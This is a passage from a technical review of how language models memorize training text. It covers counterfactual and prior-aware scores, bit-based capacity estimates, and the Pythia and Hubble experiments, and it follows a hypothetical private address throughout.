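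Recitation and recollection were also more likely when the prompt was unusual and the continuation was predictable. Prashanth and colleagues suggest that an unusual prompt serves as a unique index to the text that followed it in training. "Mara Ellwood," would be a good index, but the house number after it is hard to predict.

Ghosh and colleagues checked how many apparently memorized texts a model might reproduce for other reasons. They took 10,000 texts that a Pythia model with one billion parameters had reproduced and gave the same prompts to OLMo-1B, which had trained on a different collection. OLMo-1B reproduced 52% of the texts with at least 90% accuracy. They infer that these texts are predictable from context and that measures based on recitation therefore overstate privacy risks. This inference is convincing for a list of consecutive dates, but less so for the Bible passage and the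 licence notice among their examples, because both models may well have trained on many copies of those.

### Common endings

A cheaper test needs only the finished model. Tiwari and colleagues split a text into a prefix p and an ending s and start from Bayes' rule:

P(s | p) = P(s) × P(p | s) / P(p)

The ending can be probable after the prefix because it is common everywhere, which makes P(s) large, or because it belongs to this prefix in particular. Their measure, prior-aware memorization, therefore has two conditions:

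P(s | p) > m  and  P(s | p) / P(s) > n

The first condition means the ending is likely enough for the model to generate it. The second means the ending is much more likely after this prefix than elsewhere. The estimate of P(s) is the ending's average probability after 5,000 random passages from the training data.

For the 50 Wikipedia passages mentioned earlier, the logarithm of this ratio correlated at 0.71 with the counterfactual score. The OUT models' training data excluded the exact pair of prefix and ending but kept other occurrences of the ending. A common name like "United States of America" could therefore score low under both measures. Fifty passages and one type of small model are enough to show that the two measures are related, but not that the ratio can replace the counterfactual score in large models.

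Tiwari and colleagues then tested the open models OPT and LLaMA. In the largest versions, 55% to 90% of the sequences that counted as memorized under the first condition alone failed the second. The share was highest for four-token names, many of them places or politicians. They also tested 1,000 sequences that each occurred only once in the Pile. About 40% of those that counted as memorized had statistically common endings, which a model could have guessed even though the sequences were rare.

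These percentages depend on n, which the researchers set separately for each model using endings they considered easy to predict. Even if an ending is common, a model might not have produced it without training on it. Thousands of copies of the bakery's slogan after different sentences would raise P(s) and lower the ratio, even though the model learned the slogan from those copies. Tiwari and colleagues saw signs of this in their small test, where the ratio levelled off for texts with high counterfactual scores.

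Mara Ellwood's address would fail for the opposite reason, because its probability after her name is only 1 in 100,000. The researchers required at least 1 in 100 for short endings and 1 in 10,000 for long ones. The ratio could still be very high, since the address would be far less likely after a random passage. Someone looking for stored secrets should therefore calculate the ratio before discarding texts that are hard to extract.

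The share of memorized sequences that passed both conditions generally fell as models grew, whereas Prashanth and colleagues found that the share classed as recollection grew. Both trends can occur if larger models reproduce more rare sequences partly because they better predict common endings.

### Added pressure to memorize

The measures above compare texts under ordinary training. Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, changed the training loss to see which texts a model would store better if it had a stronger incentive. Their loss is

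L = (1 − α) × L_standard + α × L_sharpened

where L_standard is the usual NLL. L_sharpened is the NLL at a temperature τ of 0.1, which makes the probabilities more extreme. At α = 0 training is normal, and a higher α adds pressure to rank the right token first.

Researchers sorted training sequences into three equal groups by how common their tokens were, then measured the model's loss on the end of each sequence given its beginning.

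| Token frequency | Loss at α = 0 | Loss at α = 0.8 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 32.40 | 27.21 | 5.19 |
| Middle | 31.89 | 26.58 | 5.31 |
| Rare | 36.76 | 29.69 | 7.07 |

The rare group had the highest loss throughout, but its loss fell the most. Zhang and Emami conclude that frequent sequences are easier to memorize, which is true when judged by final loss but not by the reduction in loss. The middle group had a slightly lower loss than the high-frequency group, so the groups don't rank simply by frequency. Loss also fell for sequences that occurred only once in the data, so the effect did not require repetition.

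The gradient may explain why rare text gained more. The sharpened loss pushes up the correct token's logit with strength (1 − p_τ)/τ, where p_τ is the token's probability after sharpening. Suppose only two tokens are in contention. If the correct token's logit is 1 lower than the other's, the standard push is 0.73 and the sharpened push is almost 10. If it is 1 higher, the standard push is 0.27 and the sharpened push is below 0.001. The added term therefore concentrates on tokens that the model doesn't yet rank first, and rare text probably contains more of them. Zhang and Emami instead describe the effect as stronger reinforcement of already confident predictions, but their formula doesn't support that in this example.

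Every model trained on the same sequences, so the reduction is not a counterfactual score. Without a similar group of unseen sequences, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from storing these particular texts. The groups also differ in their tokens, so we can conclude little about an address made of common tokens.

### Recall of rarely stated facts

A model may learn a fact from a document without learning the document's wording, and users usually ask for facts in their own words. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) found that models answered a factual question more accurately when more training documents mentioned both the question's entities and the answer's. Further tests indicated that the relation was causal. The paper estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with few such documents.

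The dependence on frequency has persisted in newer models. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) had 38 models list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked the titles, authors and other details. The topics ranged from fewer than 50 published works to millions. For the 16 models with known sizes, a formula based only on the logarithms of model size and topic size explained 60% of the variation in the quality of the references. This is indirect evidence about individual facts, because a large topic has more famous papers to choose from and a model can do well on it without knowing the obscure ones.

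A model can contain a fact and still fail to recall it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it when given the original text that preceded it, typically about 100 words. For the fact to count as known, the model also had to answer four differently worded questions about it, two of which asked for the subject instead of the object.

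GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25% to 33% of them without first writing out intermediate reasoning. Encoding rates for popular and obscure facts differed by only a few percentage points, but recall rates often differed by more than 25 points. With intermediate reasoning, the models recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly.

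Calderon and colleagues had no OUT models, so some correct completions may be good guesses, although they tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess. Facts from Wikipedia also tend to appear on other websites, so even the obscure ones are better covered than Mara Ellwood's address. Still, the gap between encoding and recall suggests that privacy tests can miss stored text. A model might complete the address after the chess club's own text but fail when someone asks where she lives, so a wrong answer to that question would be weak evidence that the model hadn't stored the address.

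## Storage measured in bits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, proposed measuring storage by the number of bits a model saves when used to compress a text. This measure doesn't depend on what the model outputs.

### Memorization as compression

Arithmetic coding uses a model's predictions to encode a text x in about −log₂ p(x) bits, where p(x) is the probability the model gives to x. Texts the model predicts better therefore get shorter codes. The code length is the text's negative log-likelihood (NLL) in bits, which equals the NLL in nats divided by about 0.693.

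Morris and colleagues start from entropy, written H, the average number of bits it takes to write something down. If M is a model trained on the data set X, then everything M contains about X comes to

H(X) − H(X | M)

which is the number of bits that having the model saves. Much of this saving comes from grammar and common facts. To separate it out, they bring in the true distribution of text, P, and define

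unintended memorization = H(X | P) − H(X | P, M)

This is the number of bits the model still saves in describing the training data to someone who already knows P. Brown and colleagues used the same quantity in their theorem about singletons. The rest of the bits the model saves count as generalization.

Entropy describes random draws, while a question about privacy concerns one text and one finished model. For that case, Morris and colleagues replace entropy with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the text. No general method can compute this length, so they approximate it with code lengths. A reference model stands in for P, and the coder uses whichever of the two models predicts the text better. The result is

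unintended memorization of x = max(0, log₂ p_M(x) − log₂ p_ref(x))

Suppose Mara Ellwood's address has ten tokens, and a code that treats all tokens as equally likely uses 16 bits for each, or 160 bits in all. After her name, a reference model gives the address a probability of one in a billion, which is 29.9 bits. The trained model gives it one in 100,000, or 16.6 bits, and so saves 143.4 bits. Of these, 130.1 are generalization, because the reference model saves them too, and 13.3 are unintended memorization. Given the opening words of the bakery's slogan, both models need less than a tenth of a bit for the rest, so the unintended memorization is about zero.

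### One reference model or many OUT models

The bit measure needs only the trained model and a reference, whereas the counterfactual scores took 400 training runs for each text collection. It also applies to a particular model, while a counterfactual score describes an average over many runs of a training procedure. Because its scores are in bits, researchers can add them up across many texts and compare the total with the size of the model.

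Morris and colleagues describe counterfactual memorization as an instance of their definition. The two measures can disagree in practice, because an OUT model differs from the trained model only in its training data, and a reference model may differ in other ways. Suppose a small model needs 40 bits to encode the address when trained without the chess club's page and 32 when trained with it, while a stronger reference model needs 29.9. The page reduces the small model's encoding by eight bits, but the model's measured unintended memorization is zero. A weak reference model causes the opposite error, because the score includes general knowledge that the reference lacks.

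For real text, Morris and colleagues used a reference model trained on a larger collection that included the texts under study. This model may have stored some of the same details, which would lower the scores.

### How much a model can store

Using random strings removes the problem of choosing a reference. If every token is an independent, uniform draw from a known vocabulary, no string helps to predict another, and the true distribution gives an exact code length. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) repeated the experiment in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* with strings of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token takes 11 bits, so each string takes 704. If a trained model encodes a string in 104 bits, it must have stored 600 bits about that string.

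Morris and colleagues trained small models on larger and larger sets of random strings. The total number of bits a model stored rose with the size of the set and then levelled off. They took this plateau as the model's capacity, which grew in proportion to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits each. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised capacity by only 9%, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

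According to its abstract, the paper covers models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters, but the models trained on random strings had only 100,000 to 20 million. The paper used the larger models to test a separate formula for membership inference. A 2026 version, retitled *How much can language models memorize?*, keeps the estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter.

If the figure held for a model as large as Motif 3, its 314 billion parameters could store about 1.1 trillion bits, or 141 gigabytes. Spread evenly over 12.5 trillion training tokens, that is 0.09 bits per token. The 13.3 bits for Mara Ellwood's address would be about 15 times the average for ten tokens. But a model can store more about some texts than others, so a capacity figure limits the total and gives little information about any one text.

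### Disagreement about the capacity figure

Other experiments give different numbers. Allen-Zhu and Li (*Physics of Language Models*, 2025) used artificial data sets to measure how many bits of factual knowledge models stored. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, 2026) used random facts, each linking a subject and a relation to an object. Song and Ye (*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, 2026) had models learn random labels. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, 2026) used random strings of zeros and ones.

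| Study | Material stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Random token strings, all parameters trained | 3.95 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random token strings | 3.51–3.83 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, six largest sets | 2.04–2.19 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Artificial facts | 2 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels | 0.785 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random binary strings | 0.5–1 |

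Part of the spread comes from the length of training. Tan and colleagues' measurement rose from 3.04 after 16,000 steps to 3.95 after 256,000, and was still rising slightly. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored 2 bits per parameter if they saw each fact 1,000 times during training, but only 1 bit if they saw it 100 times. The criterion for storage also matters. Nguyen and colleagues counted a whole string as stored once the model predicted 90% of its bits correctly. Song and Ye used the largest amount their models stored over a limited range of data sets, so their figure shows what training achieved, not the most the architecture could store.

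Basareh and colleagues object to the method. With a fixed batch size and number of steps, a model trains on each item half as often when the data set doubles. A plateau may then appear because the model had too little training, rather than because its parameters could store no more. They also argue that earlier studies tuned too few training settings. In their own experiments, they trained models on the whole data set at every step, for up to 40,000 steps. The width a model needed to store all the facts grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts.

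The models behind that result also needed an embedding for every entity, and in the largest test these embeddings made up 99% of the parameters. When all parameters are counted, storage levelled off at about 2.2 bits per parameter, so the result does not show that small models can hold almost unlimited data. The criticism is therefore a good reason to distrust the exact figure of 3.6, but a weaker reason to doubt that capacity is limited to a few bits per parameter.

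### Real text beyond capacity

Morris and colleagues then trained models on web text with duplicates removed. With the smallest training sets, the models stored nearly everything and could complete any training text from its first 32 tokens. Once a data set held more information than a model could store, unintended memorization per text fell, and the model began to predict new text better. It could no longer store each text separately, so it gained more from learning patterns that many texts share.

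Extraction fell too, until the models completed training texts hardly more often than texts they had never seen. Morris and colleagues conclude that with enough deduplicated data, successful extraction comes from generalization. This holds on average, so a model may still store a few texts almost completely.

### Texts with rare words

To see which texts those were, they compared each training text's unintended memorization with its TF-IDF score. TF-IDF, which Li, Larson and Leach used to give distinctive tokens more weight in the loss, here gives a single score to a whole text d:

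TF-IDF(d) = (1/|d|) Σ log(|D| / n_w)

The sum runs over the |d| words in the text, |D| is the number of texts in the training set, and n_w is the number of times the word w occurs in the set. With natural logarithms and a training set of 260,000 texts, a word that occurs once contributes 12.5, and one that occurs 26,000 times contributes 2.3. A high average means the text consists largely of rare words.

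Unintended memorization rose strongly with a text's TF-IDF score. Of the 20 most memorized texts, 17 contained words in non-Latin scripts, such as Japanese, Chinese and Hebrew. The text with the highest TF-IDF score, a string of Japanese words, had the third-highest memorization, and the model reproduced all of it from a single token.

This is the most direct measured support for the claim that language models memorize rare tokens more. Zhang and colleagues had inferred the link from examples, and Dankers and colleagues had measured it only in translation models. Morris and colleagues give the number of training texts as 260,000 in one place and 2¹⁶, about 65,500, in another, and the scores they list are too high for the printed formula. Neither problem necessarily affects the ranking. A bigger limitation is that the data set was so small that the model almost certainly went over it many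 times, so it saw the Japanese text repeatedly even though that text was rare in the data.

The measurement also depends on the reference model. A reference trained mostly on English predicts Japanese badly, so it assigns even ordinary Japanese a long code, which leaves more bits to save. With a reference that predicts Japanese well, some of those bits would count as generalization.

### Foreign script and personal details

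In an English collection, a line of Japanese is rare because both its tokens and their order are unusual. Mara Ellwood's address is rare mainly because of the order of its tokens. "Ellwood" and "Quarrier" would raise the TF-IDF score of the chess club's page, but "47" and "Lane" would not, and the page's ordinary words would lower the average. TF-IDF could easily rank a page with a private phone number below a page with a few words of Greek.

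Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a model with half a billion parameters to answer questions about invented personnel records, training a small set of added parameters in three passes over the data. Some questions asked for a random eight-digit identifier that appeared only in the training answer. Each identifier carries 26.4 bits, and how many of those bits the model stored depended on how many times the identifier appeared in the data.

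| Appearances in the data | Bits stored, of 26.4 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 |
| 16 | 23.8 |

Digits are common tokens, so a model can store most of a secret that contains no rare tokens. But after a single appearance, 21.9 bits of uncertainty remain, equivalent to a choice among about four million equally likely numbers. The model has learned something about the identifier, but far too little to reveal it. Tan and colleagues also point out that we can't tell from the number of stored bits what a particular attacker can extract.

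The Japanese text is good evidence that models store text the rest of the data doesn't predict, but weak evidence about facts stated once in common tokens, for which models may store only a few bits.

### Rare tokens as lookup keys

Rare tokens may also help a model retrieve stored text. The Japanese text began with a token that probably occurred almost nowhere else in the training data, so the model had learned few other continuations for it.

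In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) tested which prompt tokens trigger memorized text in GPT-Neo 125M, the smallest model in its family. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of 13,450 passages from its training data, and it recited the next 50 exactly for 442 of them. They then replaced the tokens of each prompt one at a time with random ones. In one passage, replacing the word "email" cut the number of correct tokens from 50 to about 5, even though the word came about 20 tokens before the recited part.

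Several analyses by Stoehr and colleagues pointed to one attention head, a component that determines how much the model draws on each earlier token. This head, in one of the lowest layers, attended mostly to rare tokens, and its attention had a correlation of −0.97 with how common a token was. The researchers suggest that the model may identify a passage by its rare words and use them to look up the rest.

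They offer this as a hypothesis, but they calculated the correlation over all the passages, including those the model couldn't recite, so the head may do the same for any text. Most of the recited examples they print are boilerplate, such as newsletter sign-up forms and a trademark notice from Major League Baseball. There, distinctive words prompted the model to reproduce text that was itself common.

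In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) found that a model trained on Wikipedia text learned to predict nouns, names and numbers in its training data sooner than verbs and adjectives. They suspected that names and numbers identify individual texts, and tested this by putting a unique number, stored as its own new token, in front of each text. The model then memorized the texts faster. Adding the new tokens to the vocabulary without using them also had some effect, but a smaller one. Tirumala and colleagues note that this matters for privacy because sensitive information is often a name or a number. However, they measured plain accuracy on the training data, with no OUT models. A Wikipedia article repeats its subject's name many times, so the model could have predicted some names by copying them from earlier in the article.

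A key need not contain a rare token. Nguyen and colleagues trained models on strings made up only of zeros and ones, and the models still learned to tell the strings apart and complete them. In single-layer models, the attention heads passed on information about which string it was, and the feed-forward part, which processes each position separately, stored the continuation. When the researchers trained such a model on a second set of strings, it forgot the first. When they put the old feed-forward part back but kept the new attention heads, the model regained some of its accuracy on the first set.

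The models also got better at memorizing as they trained. After long training on random strings, the largest single-layer model could store some new strings after one exposure. Ordinary text provides much less training of this kind, so the result shows only that storage from a single exposure is possible. This means the full name "Mara Ellwood" could lead a model to produce her address even if "Mara" and "Ellwood" were each common.

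## Pythia and Hubble: models that read web text once

Most evidence so far that language models memorize rare text comes from models that trained on it many times, as Zhang and colleagues' models did over 60 epochs. A large model usually trains on an ordinary web page once, or a few times at most. The ideal way to test what a model memorizes from a single pass would be to train hundreds of large models on different subsets of the web, but nobody can afford that.

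Two public families of models allow comparisons that require less computation. Pythia's developers released their models at many points during training, along with the exact order of the data. Hubble's developers planted texts at random in the training data of some models and left them out of otherwise similar ones.

### Estimating the effect from one training run

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) estimated counterfactual memorization in Pythia without training any new models. Their paper, *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, used difference-in-differences, which economists use to estimate the effect of a policy without a controlled experiment. The method compares the change over time in a group that the policy affected with the change in a group that it didn't.

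Here the "policy" is training on a batch, the set of texts that a model processes in one update. The comparison group is a validation set that the model never trains on. Suppose the average negative log-likelihood (NLL) per token changes like this:

| | Just before training on the batch | At a later checkpoint | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts in the batch | 2.60 | 2.45 | 0.15 |
| Validation texts | 2.50 | 2.40 | 0.10 |

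Loss on the validation texts fell by 0.10 nats per token because the model got better at predicting text in general. Loss on the batch fell by 0.15, so the estimated memorization is the difference, 0.05. The batch texts were harder from the start, and their loss is still higher at the later checkpoint. Comparing the two losses only at that checkpoint would therefore have wrongly suggested that training on the batch did harm.

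In symbols, let Y(g, c) be the average log-likelihood, at checkpoint c, of the texts the model trained on at step g, and let ∞ stand for the validation set. Then

memorization(g, c) = [Y(g, c) − Y(g, g−1)] − [Y(∞, c) − Y(∞, g−1)]

The method assumes that training on a batch has no effect before it happens, which is almost certainly true. It also assumes parallel trends, meaning that without training on the batch, the model's average loss on it would have fallen by as much as its average loss on the validation texts. The batch can be harder or easier than the validation texts, as long as nothing except training on it makes the loss on it fall at a different rate.

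The parallel trends assumption is plausible for an average over many randomly ordered texts, but not for a single text. Suppose the loss on the chess club's page would have fallen by 0.30 anyway, because the model was learning how village websites are written. Comparing the page with the validation average would wrongly attribute 0.20 of that fall to memorization. Over many texts, such deviations roughly cancel out, so the method gives one figure per batch. It can't rank the texts within a batch or show whether the rare ones account for most of the effect. Comparing only the rare texts in a batch with equally rare validation texts would come closer to showing whether they do.

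In return, the figure describes one particular model, as the bit measure does.

### Model size, learning rate and data order

Lesci and colleagues studied all eight sizes of Pythia, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, in the versions trained on a deduplicated copy of the Pile. Training ran for about one and a half passes over 207 billion tokens, and the main analysis covers only the first pass. Because the developers had saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the researchers treated every 1,000 batches as one group and sampled 100 sequences from each group. They call the grid of estimates for every group at every checkpoint a memorization profile.

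Right after training on a group, the models predicted it better than they otherwise would have. This initial improvement was largest early in training and shrank as the learning rate fell. Much of the improvement on each group faded with further training. The smallest model retained no measurable effect, larger models retained more, and what remained after 25,000 further steps stayed roughly level. By the end of the first pass, the effect was strongest for the most recent groups, and the estimates for many groups were no longer distinguishable from zero.

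A statistically insignificant estimate from 100 sequences does not prove that nothing remained. Averaging also hides single details, as it does in scores for whole documents. In a sequence of about 2,000 tokens, a drop of 9.2 nats in the NLL of Mara Ellwood's address would lower the average by less than 0.005 nats per token.

The profiles had similar shapes across model sizes. Even the 410-million-parameter model's profile predicted that of the 12-billion-parameter model well, though the profiles of the two smallest models predicted it less well. This supports using small models as stand-ins for large ones, at least for averages.

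Lesci and colleagues suggest that the learning rate explains the effect of data order. Large steps early in training store new text strongly but also overwrite old text, while the smaller steps near the end leave earlier traces intact. Pythia's developers had predicted that models would memorize later text more, but their first experiments found no effect of order. Pythia's lead developer and others describe in *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) how later studies with better methods confirmed the prediction.

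Late text is not always memorized better. In *Apertus* (2025), a report on open models of two sizes, book excerpts from the first nine trillion tokens of training seemed more strongly memorized than excerpts from the next three trillion. Any effect must be slight, because both models' recall of the excerpts stayed at the level for unseen text even after 128 exposures, which the report presents as successful mitigation. In OpenAI's fine-tuning experiment with hidden codes, the model stored late codes best when the learning rate was constant and worst when it shrank towards the end. Less training follows a late text to overwrite it, but if the learning rate is already tiny, the model also learns less from that text in the first place. The outcome probably depends on how far the learning rate falls.

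### Memorized text that other training overwrites

Averages over batches can't explain why a model ends up reproducing particular sequences. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, followed individual sequences through Pythia's training and divided each change in their loss among the causes of the update. These causes are the sequence itself, the other texts in the batch, and weight decay, which shrinks the parameters. For each of them,

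change in loss = −(sensitivity × size of the update × alignment)

Sensitivity is how strongly the sequence's loss reacts to changes in the parameters. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between this part of the update and the direction in parameter space that would lower the sequence's loss fastest. A positive alignment means this part of the update helps the model predict the sequence, zero means it has no effect, and a negative alignment means it makes the model forget the sequence.

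The main results are for the one-billion-parameter model. The researchers used the same memorization test and terms as Prashanth and colleagues. They called a memorized sequence "recited" if it occurred more than five times in the training data and "recollected" if it occurred five times or fewer.

| Sequences | Alignment with their own update | Alignment with other training text |
|---|---|---|
| Recited | 0.3 to 0.4 | Increasingly negative |
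| Recollected | About 0.25 | Near zero |
| Not memorized | About 0.18 | Near zero |

Even the update from training on a sequence is far from perfectly aligned with that sequence, partly because the optimizer rescales each parameter's step according to the size of recent gradients. Still, one training step moves the model more directly towards a sequence it will memorize than towards one it will not.

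The last column suggests why recited text needs so many copies. Updates from other texts and from weight decay keep raising its loss, mostly through the lower layers, and only further copies can bring it back down. Recollected sequences need only a few copies because they depend on directions in parameter space that other updates hardly disturb. The overwriting was weaker in larger models, which fits the finding that they forget less.

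This explanation rests on only 32 sequences per class. The researchers also had to simulate the updates by adding the sequences to a batch at each saved checkpoint. They had no record of the optimizer's state, so they estimated part of it and left out momentum, the carry-over from earlier updates.

Another problem is that a rare sequence counts as recollected only if the finished model can still reproduce it. If other training had overwritten it, it would have been classed as unmemorized. The near-zero alignment therefore describes the rare texts that survived and doesn't show that rare text in general is safe from overwriting. However, the unmemorized sequences also had alignments near zero, so the recited text is the unusual group.

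The timing is harder to reconcile with storage of rare text. By about step 1,000, when the model had processed roughly 1% of the data, its loss was already lower on recollected sequences than on unmemorized ones. A sequence that occurs five times in randomly ordered data has only about a 5% chance of having appeared by then, so training on the recollected sequences can't explain most of the early gap. Those sequences were probably easier to predict from the start, or they had near-duplicates that a count of exact matches missed.

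### Completions that look like one-shot memorization

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, had already found this kind of problem in Pythia. From a sample of 5,000 sequences, they looked at those the 6.9-billion-parameter model had memorized. Of these, 94% occurred at least once per five million training sequences, or about 20 times in one pass over the deduplicated Pile. They examined the remaining 6% by hand.

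| Type | Share of the low-frequency cases |
|---|---|
| Template whose variable parts usually appear in the prompt | 54% |
| Variant of other text, differing in spacing, punctuation or wording | 21% |
| Regular pattern, such as a numbered list | 17% |
| Combination of frequent phrases | 8% |

In each case, either the string search had undercounted how often the text appeared, or a checkpoint saved before the model trained on the sequence could already produce it. Huang and colleagues call this kind of single-shot memorization an illusion.

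A retraining experiment supports this. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes 1,000 sequences from the training data of OLMo-2-1B that the model could complete word for word, many of them licences and other boilerplate. The researchers removed every exact copy from the data and trained again, and the new model still completed a significant fraction. Near-duplicates presumably remained, so we can't tell whether the new model guessed these sequences or had memorized slightly different versions of them. The result still shows that a model can sometimes complete a sequence that occurs once in its training data even if that copy is removed.

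Huang and colleagues also tested a single exposure. They continued training two Pythia models from step 80,000, put a passage of recent internet text into the first batch, and checked every ten steps how many consecutive tokens of the passage each model could reproduce. Recall peaked 25 to 100 steps after the exposure. With batches of 128 sequences, the larger model reproduced 12 tokens on average at its peak. It reproduced 5 when the researchers shuffled the tokens of each passage, which keeps the vocabulary the same but removes most of the structure.

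Twelve tokens would be enough for Mara Ellwood's address. But this figure is the longest run over many prompts, and it includes words that the model could have guessed. It also fell sharply as batches grew, and Pythia's actual batches contained 1,024 sequences. The researchers also used a fresh optimizer for this test, which they say gives the first few batches too much influence. An address is less predictable than prose, so the result for shuffled text may be closer to her case.

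With repeated exposure, the models usually reproduced longer stretches of the original passages than of the shuffled ones, but their perplexity fell faster on the shuffled passages they memorized. Extraction and counterfactual measures disagree in the same way about frequent and rare strings.

More recent work confirms that models need repetition to recite text. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, von Arx and Dieudonné (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model for one epoch on about 103 billion tokens, including 33,720 book excerpts that appeared between one and 128 times. They gave the model 100 tokens from an excerpt and counted the next 32 as extractable if the model assigned them a joint probability of at least 0.1%. Only about 1% of the tested passages met this standard. Even fewer were extractable from a second model, which often had to fill in a missing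 middle part during training. Each copy of an excerpt had its gap in a different place, so repetition reinforced any one continuation less.

### Texts planted at random in Hubble

Researchers studying natural text can't easily tell whether a model reproduces a sentence because the sentence is simple or because it was repeated in the training data. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, avoided this problem by randomly choosing which texts to plant and how often. They trained models with one billion and eight billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text. Each model had a standard version and a perturbed version, whose training data also contained the planted texts.

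The planted material included book passages, recent Wikipedia passages, invented biographies, chats and test questions. Each text appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, as a separate document among the ordinary ones. Together, the copies made up only 0.08% of the smaller data set and 0.016% of the larger. The researchers removed web pages that overlapped with the planted texts so that the number of copies would be accurate.

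Both data sets contained the same planted texts, but the models trained on the larger one, with 500 billion tokens, memorized them less on nearly every test. Wei and colleagues call this dilution. It probably works through forgetting. A text with 16 copies appears about every 3,000 updates in the smaller run and every 15,000 in the larger, so other text has five times as long to overwrite it between copies. Two data sizes are too few to establish an exact rule. Larger models also memorized more at the same number of copies, so a developer who increases both the model and the data may gain little privacy.

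Timing had a stronger effect. In six more models with one billion parameters, the planted texts appeared only during one half or one quarter of training. The model that received all copies in the first quarter showed no memorization on the researchers' tests at the end of training, while the model that received them in the last quarter memorized more than the one that trained on copies throughout. Memorization declined after the copies stopped, even for texts with 256 copies.

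This need not conflict with Eichin and colleagues' finding that Pythia could predict more than 80% of the tokens in memorized sequences by step 10,000, less than a tenth of the way through training. Duplicated text in the Pile recurs during training, whereas in these Hubble models it did not.

Wei and colleagues recommend putting sensitive data early in training, and Lesci and colleagues had made a similar suggestion. This only helps with data that a developer has recognised as sensitive and still wants to use, so it would probably miss pages like the chess club's.

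### One, four and sixteen copies

The planted biographies closely resemble the directory in which Mara Ellwood's address might appear. They all follow one template, but each has a different name, birthplace, university, birth date, email address, occupation and identification number.

One way to measure the copies' effect is to compare the loss on a text that appeared in the data with the loss on a similar text that didn't. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen planted text has a lower loss than a similar text that wasn't in the data, so 0.50 means no effect. The same comparison serves as a simple membership test, which the next section discusses. All the models trained on 500 billion tokens. The standard model trained on none of the planted texts, so its figures differ from 0.50 only by chance.

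| Text and model | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, 8 billion parameters | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Biographies, 1 billion parameters | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Biographies, standard 8-billion model | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Passages from little-read books, 8 billion | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Passages from little-read books, 1 billion | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Passages from little-read books, standard 8-billion model | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

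A single copy had at most a slight effect, even in the larger model. For the book passages, the larger model's figure of 0.54 is barely above the standard model's 0.52. Sixteen copies clearly lowered the loss, and lowered it more for biographies than for passages.

Other tests detected memorization at different numbers of copies. In the larger model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably lowered the loss on it, but the model continued passages word for word only at 16 copies. At 16 copies, it also supplied missing biographical details with nearly 100% accuracy when the prompt contained most of the rest of the biography, but with much lower accuracy when the prompt contained only the name.

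One copy did improve accuracy on three sets of test questions in the models trained on 100 billion tokens. Two of these tests ask the model to choose between given answers, so a small change in probability can change which one it picks. Text can therefore affect a model's answers even when the model has stored it too weakly to recite it.

Wei and colleagues also trained models on paraphrased biographies, so that each sequence was rare but the details recurred. The larger of these models could still supply the details. When the biographies appeared many times in training and the prompt gave only a name, it was more accurate than the model trained on exact copies. The number of times a fact appears can therefore matter even if no sentence repeats.

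A rough calculation from the table shows how much each copy added. If the losses of planted and absent texts follow normal distributions with equal spread, a probability of A corresponds to a drop in average loss of

d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(A)

standard deviations, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For biographies in the larger model, this gives 0.13 for one copy, 0.55 for four and 1.79 for sixteen. A single exposure thus lowered the loss by about an eighth of the normal variation between biographies, and the average effect per copy stayed between 0.11 and 0.14.

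These figures measure the combined effect of all copies, while Zhang and colleagues' score measures the effect of removing one document and leaving its near-duplicates in place. If each copy adds about the same amount, removing one of 16 identical biographies would lower the model's performance on that text almost as much as removing a unique biography would. Zhang and colleagues' scores fell with duplication because, after 60 epochs, their models had already learned much of a document's content from a single near-duplicate. In a model that trains on each copy once, rare text may score higher than common text on the counterfactual measure only when the common text has enough copies to bring its loss close to the minimum.

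## What an outsider can recover about a rare record

Training on the chess club's page may make a model better at predicting Mara Ellwood's address without giving a stranger any practical way to learn it. An outsider usually has only the finished model, so they can't retrain it to compute the page's counterfactual score. They can try membership inference, which tests whether a text they already have was in the training data, or extraction, which tries to get the model to output training text they haven't seen.

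### From the score to a membership test

The counterfactual score is the gap between the average performance of IN and OUT models, while a membership test is used to infer whether a single model is IN or OUT.

If performance M lies between 0 and 1, as accuracy does, a high score guarantees that some membership test works. The score can be written as

mem(x) = ∫₀¹ [Pr(M > t | IN) − Pr(M > t | OUT)] dt

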